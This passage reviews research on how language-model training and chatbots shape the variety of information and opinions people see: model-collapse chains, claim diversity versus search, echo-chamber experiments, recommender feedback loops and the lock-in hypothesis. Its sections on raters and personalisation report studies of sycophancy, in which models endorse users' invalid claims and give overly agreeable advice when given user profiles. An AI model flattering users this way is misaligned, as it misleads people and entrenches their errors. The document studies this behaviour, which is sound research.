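Kovač and colleagues also tracked political slant, using tweets by US senators. They made five datasets, with the share of left-wing tweets ranging from 0% to 100%, and had a language model rate the slant of the output. A strong lean to either side in the human tweets weakened over the generations. A moderate left-wing lean became stronger, and a moderate right-wing lean turned into a left-wing one. Neutral tweets generally became more common and extreme ones rarer.

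A single tendency could produce all of these seemingly contradictory results. Suppose slant runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and training moves every chain halfway towards −0.3, the models' own default. A chain that starts at −0.9 ends at −0.6, and one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.3, so both leans weaken. A chain that starts at −0.1 moves to −0.2, which amplifies its lean, and one that starts at 0.1 moves to −0.1, which reverses it. If this explanation is right, repeated training brings out a slant the models already had rather than simply exaggerating the slant of the new data. Kovač and colleagues did not test this explanation, and all the tweets in their study were about American politics.

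There is less evidence about social groups. Kovač and colleagues cite *Bias Amplification*, a 2024 paper by Ze Wang and others, as showing that repeated fine-tuning can amplify bias, but they did not track stereotypes in their own chains, and neither did the other experiments described above.

In theory, the reasoning about recipes applies to social groups too. If 10% of the nurses in a corpus are men, sampling error alone will eventually remove male nurses from nine out of ten chains, so most chains become more stereotyped. A low temperature would speed this up.

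Real training also involves people. They may discard bad text or start to write more like the models they read, much as recommender systems and their users influence each other. Chains that contain only models leave out both effects, which could slow the drift or speed it up.

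## Chatbots, search engines and echo chambers

People who ask a chatbot about a subject get one answer instead of a search engine's choice of web pages. If chatbots cover fewer facts and viewpoints than those pages do, their users may learn less of what is known. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested whether chatbots cover less by counting the different claims in models' answers about a topic.

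### Counting the claims models make

Wright and colleagues chose 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop, the Berlin Wall, and people and events from 12 countries. They put each topic into 200 writing requests based on real chats and sent these to 27 models from four families: Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's GPT. A language model then split the 1.7 million answers into 69.5 million individual claims.

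To count different claims, Wright and colleagues needed software that could identify sentences making the same claim. Embeddings are unsuitable for this because even "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation have a similarity of 0.94. The researchers instead used a program that checks whether one sentence implies another, and grouped two claims together only if each implied the other. They then calculated the effective number of claims from the sizes of the groups.

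A small sample misses more of a varied model's claims than of a repetitive model's, which would make the two look more alike than they are. The share of claims that occur only once estimates how much is missing. If 300 of 1,000 claims occur once, the sample covers about 70% of the model's output. Wright and colleagues reduced the models' samples to the same coverage before comparing them.

The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reports a comparison of AI models with Google, using the first 20 suitable search results for each topic as a baseline. Even GPT-5, the most varied model, gave at least 18.7% less varied information than Google.

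The true gap is probably larger, because the search sample covered less than 20% of the available claims and so understates their variety. But the score counts false and irrelevant claims too, and Wright and colleagues caution that variety has to be weighed against accuracy and relevance. The score also doesn't reflect how people typically use search engines or chatbots, since few people read 20 pages on a topic and almost nobody sends 200 requests about it.

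Newer models made more varied claims in three of the four families, with sharp rises for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. Qwen models hardly changed, and the largest Llama models became less varied. Knowledge collapse means that the range of available information shrinks over time, so a rising trend is evidence against it, at least so far. The paper's 2025 version had "knowledge collapse" in its title and concluded that nearly all models gave less varied information than search. The team later renamed the paper *What and Whose Knowledge?*. Its first author, Dustin Wright, said in September 2026 that every model tested gave more uniform information than a Google search.

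### Model size, retrieval and language

Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. The estimated effective number of claims was about 1,640 for small models, 1,370 for medium ones and 1,220 for large ones. Models of different sizes in one family usually learn from similar text, so the composition of the data is unlikely to explain the difference. Wright and colleagues point to evidence that larger models memorise more, but they did not test why larger models' claims are less varied.

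Retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, had a bigger effect. It raised the effective number from about 1,050 to 1,790 on average, without any change to the models or their training data. The passages came from the same Google results as the baseline, so part of the variety in the outputs came from those pages. If AI-written text came to dominate the web, retrieval would lose much of this benefit, for the same reason that training on such text can reduce variety.

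The benefit was also larger for topics about the United States, India, Russia, France and China than for topics about most other countries. Wright and colleagues searched from the US region, which may have turned up less varied pages about some places. Across countries, the variety of the search results correlated with the gain from retrieval (0.73). A developer who wants better coverage of Ethiopian history might therefore do well to start with the documents the system searches, which are much easier to change than a pretraining corpus.

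Without retrieval, the models' claims about a country matched English Wikipedia better than Wikipedia in the local language. The gap was statistically significant for five of eight countries, and the local-language match was not significantly better for any of them. Knowledge that nobody has written down in English may therefore be missing from the answers. Asking in another language does not necessarily help. *One world, one opinion?* (Goethals and Rhue, 2025) asked models in ten languages to name the most prominent people in various fields, and a small number of figures dominated the answers across languages.

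Asking several models may help more. The most varied models from the four families made quite different sets of claims, though they all differed even more from the search pages. This fits the earlier finding that models often share a theme but fewer specific points.

### A narrow supply of views and an echo chamber

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* argues that a chatbot can be correct and still narrow people's access to knowledge if it keeps offering one explanation where several are valid. This narrow supply of explanations can affect every user in the same way. An echo chamber also requires the user or the system to select what the user sees.

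Entropy can separate the two. If V is the view an answer expresses and U is the user who receives it, then

H(V) = H(V | U) + I(V; U)

The left side is the variety of all the answers together. H(V | U) is the average variety a single user sees, and I(V; U), the mutual information, measures how much the view depends on who is asking.

Suppose half of a town supports a new airport and half opposes it. One chatbot argues for the airport in half of its answers to each person and against it in the other half. Another always agrees with the person asking. A count of claims over all answers would give both chatbots an effective number of 2, even though each person sees two views from the first chatbot and only one from the second.

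Training data limit which views a model can express competently, and so affect the range of views its users see as a group. They have much less effect on which of those views each user sees. A model trained on every opinion about an airport could give each person a balanced account, or it could persuasively repeat each person's own opinion.

### Asking questions in a chat

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) tested how people select information when they use a chatbot instead of a search engine. They asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or cancelling student debt, and then write a short essay. Some used a search engine that returned a list of articles. Others used a GPT-4 chatbot that summarised articles it retrieved, with or without references.

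All three systems drew on the same documents for each topic: 18 in favour, 20 against and nine neutral. Each participant had to make at least three queries. Sharma and colleagues calculated the percentage of each person's queries that favoured their existing view, minus the percentage that went against it. The difference was 1.5 percentage points with the search engine, 15.0 with the chatbot and 16.2 with the chatbot that gave references.

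People made only three or four queries each, so this amounts to roughly one extra one-sided query for every two people. Part of the difference may be because people typed longer and more expressive questions to the chatbot, and it is easier to see an opinion in a full sentence than in a few keywords. The two kinds of system also found articles in different ways, so participants may have seen different mixes of articles from the same collection.

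Afterwards, participants read one new article on their own side and one on the other. On a five-point agreement scale, chatbot users rated the article on their own side about 1.8 points higher than the opposing one, while search engine users rated it 0.8 points higher. But the groups did not differ in how one-sided their essays were, and their opinions on the topic hardly changed.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues biased the chatbot by removing the documents on one side from its collection and telling it in the prompt to lean towards the other. They recruited 148 new people to use chatbots that agreed or disagreed with their views, and compared them with the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment. The first two rows of the table give the percentage on the person's own side minus the percentage on the other.

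| Measure | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Disagreeing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness of queries | 42.9 | 15.6 | 12.3 |
| One-sidedness of essays | 51.7 | 34.8 | 15.6 |
| Extra agreement with the article on their own side (rating points) | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
| Move further towards their own view (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The agreeing chatbot made people's queries much more one-sided. The disagreeing chatbot made queries hardly more balanced than the neutral one did. Its users did write more balanced essays, though that difference was at the edge of statistical significance. People's opinions moved slightly further in their original direction with the agreeing chatbot, but this too could be due to chance (p = 0.053).

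People were also worse at noticing a bias they agreed with. They rated the disagreeing chatbot as biased against them, but their ratings of the agreeing chatbot did not differ reliably from those of the neutral one. A developer might therefore learn very little about an echo chamber from user complaints.

This experiment comes close to testing whether biased data create an echo chamber, but the data were documents for retrieval rather than training data, and the prompt changed along with them. Every condition used the same underlying GPT-4 model, which could reinforce opinions or challenge them depending on the documents and prompt the developer supplied.

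### Exposure to the other side

The weak effect of the disagreeing chatbot fits older research on social media. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, paid American Twitter users to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted messages from politicians and commentators from the opposing side. Republicans became more conservative on average. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but that shift could be due to chance.

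Later experiments suggest that such a backlash is not the usual result. Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets from one side or the other. News from the opposing side made people less hostile to the other party, but did not change their political opinions. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users during the 2020 US election. This had no measurable effect on polarisation.

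Adding opposing views to what people read may therefore have little effect on their opinions, whether the views come from a feed, a search engine or a chatbot. The experiments lasted weeks or months at most, so they do not rule out slower effects. Sharma and colleagues note that designs meant to encourage varied reading have often worked only for people who were already open to other views.

### Do raters reward agreement?

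Chatbots can also agree with users without being told to, which researchers call sycophancy. One common explanation is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so preference tuning teaches models to agree. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that training on human feedback can make sycophancy worse. Larger models and instruction-tuned ones were also more sycophantic on subjective questions, including political ones where the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative.

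Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for this preference in three datasets of human judgements. They defined sycophancy as endorsing a claim that needs correction or qualification, since agreement can be appropriate, for instance when the user is right. A language model rated how far each answer agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit endorsement, and whether the agreement was appropriate.

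| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH (Anthropic) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters preferred the more agreeable answer by 10.6 points in HH, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (a public site where users vote on models' answers), and only 1.5 in Community Alignment (Meta's dataset with raters from five countries). The many ties in Community Alignment do not fully explain its low figure, because with ties excluded, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in each of the first two datasets and 52% in the third.

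The datasets differed most where agreement was inappropriate. When the user made an invalid claim about morality or a personal relationship, raters on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that representative raters and more varied candidate answers may help record preferences against flattery.

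That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their instructions, their topics and the models that wrote the answers. Raters on Chatbot Arena judged replies to their own messages, while HH raters were paid to imagine that they had written the requests. Nobody trained a model on each dataset and compared the results, so it is unknown how much sycophancy Community Alignment would prevent. Several of the researchers work at Meta, which created Community Alignment.

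Language models used as judges in training can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make a judge reward agreement. They then trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with the judge's instructions either emphasising or suppressing one of these values. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the values were emphasised than when they were suppressed. This effect was modest, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Values picked at random raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

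### Personalisation

Information about the user had a larger effect than either source of training pressure. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users, each written to invite agreement. Placing a profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Conversations with a different invented user also raised it, but a long impersonal text slightly lowered it, so prompt length was not the cause.

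*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations between a chatbot and 38 American students, who made about 90 requests each on average. The researchers then asked five models for personal advice with no context, with this history, or with a short "memory profile" drawn from it. Profiles increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. The profiles made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1.

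Each model had the same training data with and without the user profile, so the profile caused the increase. But some models were more resistant to it, so training or design must also matter. Companies do not publish enough about these models to show which choices made GPT-5.1 more resistant.

The students also rated how closely explanations of political issues matched their own views. Conversation history increased the match only when the model could infer the student's politics. The students rated GPT-4.1 Mini's inferences about their views as at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. In those cases, conversation history increased the match by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

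This can happen even when the user states no opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests models with either a user's opinion or only a label for the user's identity. To adapt to a label, a model has to infer what such a person probably thinks, which means relying on a stereotype. Models learn these associations between identity and opinion from training data, so the data affect this kind of echo chamber. However, more accurate data about what different groups believe could strengthen the mirroring by improving the model's guesses.

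*Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that personalisation could create echo chambers around individual users. The evidence so far covers only the first step, in which the model moves towards the user. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured whether people's opinions then became stronger.

### How recommenders learn from their own suggestions

Recommender systems, which suggest films, products or posts, have a further problem with their training data. They learn from what people choose, but people choose partly from what the system has already shown them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*.

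Each of 100 simulated users had fixed tastes and chose one item per round. The user picked the item with the highest value of

n^(−0.8) × P

where n is the item's place in the recommended list and P is how much the user expects to like it. The tenth item has a weight of 0.16, so a user chooses it over the first only after expecting to like it more than six times as much. The data record the choice but not this handicap, and a system that learns from them mistakes a good position for popularity.

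Chaney and colleagues compared systems trained once with systems retrained after every round. To measure sameness, they divided the number of items that two users both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If two people choose ten items each and share five, the result is 5/15, or 0.33. They compared the result with the figure under ideal recommendations, because people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices.

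After a single round of training, users' choices became slightly more alike than their tastes justified, but this excess similarity then faded. With repeated training, it kept growing under every type of system except random recommendation, without making the choices any better for users. The users who benefited least from the recommendations tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'.

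Recruiting more varied users would not correct these data, because they would choose from the same lists. A developer also needs to record what each person was shown. Suppose 1,000 people are shown one film and 100 of them watch it, while 100 people are shown another and 20 watch it. The first film has five times as many viewers, but people shown the second were twice as likely to watch it. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data to allow for such differences reduced the sameness and improved the choices.

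Users' tastes were fixed in this simulation, so it shows how behaviour can converge but not how opinions harden. Evidence from real platforms is mixed. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) lists experiments and observational studies that found echo chambers in recommender systems and others that did not, and notes that reviews of the research have reached no definite conclusion.

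### A loop between language models and their users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* proposes that language models and their users can form a similar loop. People take opinions from a model and repeat them in text and feedback that a later model learns from. Most models learn from all their users together, so the result would be one shared echo chamber, which personalisation would replace with many small ones.

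The paper's mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Everybody makes their own noisy measurements. The AI combines people's beliefs, giving their stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and people treat its answer as independent evidence with a weight of λ₂. But the answer already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice. In each round trip, the old confidence is multiplied by

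(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If this value is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh all later evidence, and the group settles on a wrong answer. If the value is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push it above 1.

With a million users, far smaller weights would be enough, but the formula assumes that trust stays the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it probably falls, since a poll of five million people may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. The model also leaves out conversations between people and people who notice that the AI is repeating popular opinion. It shows what could go wrong under certain conditions, but the real weights are unknown.

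They also simulated the loop with 100 GPT-4.1 Nano agents that held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy of the model summarised the agents' opinions and presented the summary to them as expert advice. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. However, the agents had instructions about how much to trust the expert, and copies of one language model may agree more easily than people do. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) found that echo chambers in such simulations depend heavily on the set-up, including how similar connected agents are at the start and how many posts each one sees.

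Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' own messages in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward after each of three model updates, though not on every measure. Among individual heavy users, all six measures suggested a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

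The researchers call this early-stage evidence and do not know why the drops occurred. An update can change what people use a chatbot for, and someone who asks about fewer moral issues has not necessarily changed their mind about any of them. To get stronger evidence, Qiu and colleagues recommend randomly giving people different versions of a chatbot and measuring their opinions over time.

### The missing experiment

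A limited search found no experiment that varies a model's training data and then measures echo-chamber effects among its users. Sharma and colleagues measured effects on people but did not vary the training data. Hodel and West varied the training data by dividing them among several models, but they measured how well the models predicted text.

Such an experiment would need at least four chatbots. Researchers would train two on a politically mixed set of conversations and two on a one-sided set, then give one chatbot in each pair a profile of the user. They would assign people to the chatbots at random and record the range of views each person read and any change in that person's opinions. If the profile made people's views more extreme with both datasets, developers would have to change how chatbots use what they know about a person. If it did so only with the one-sided dataset, training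 on politically mixed conversations would be a remedy.
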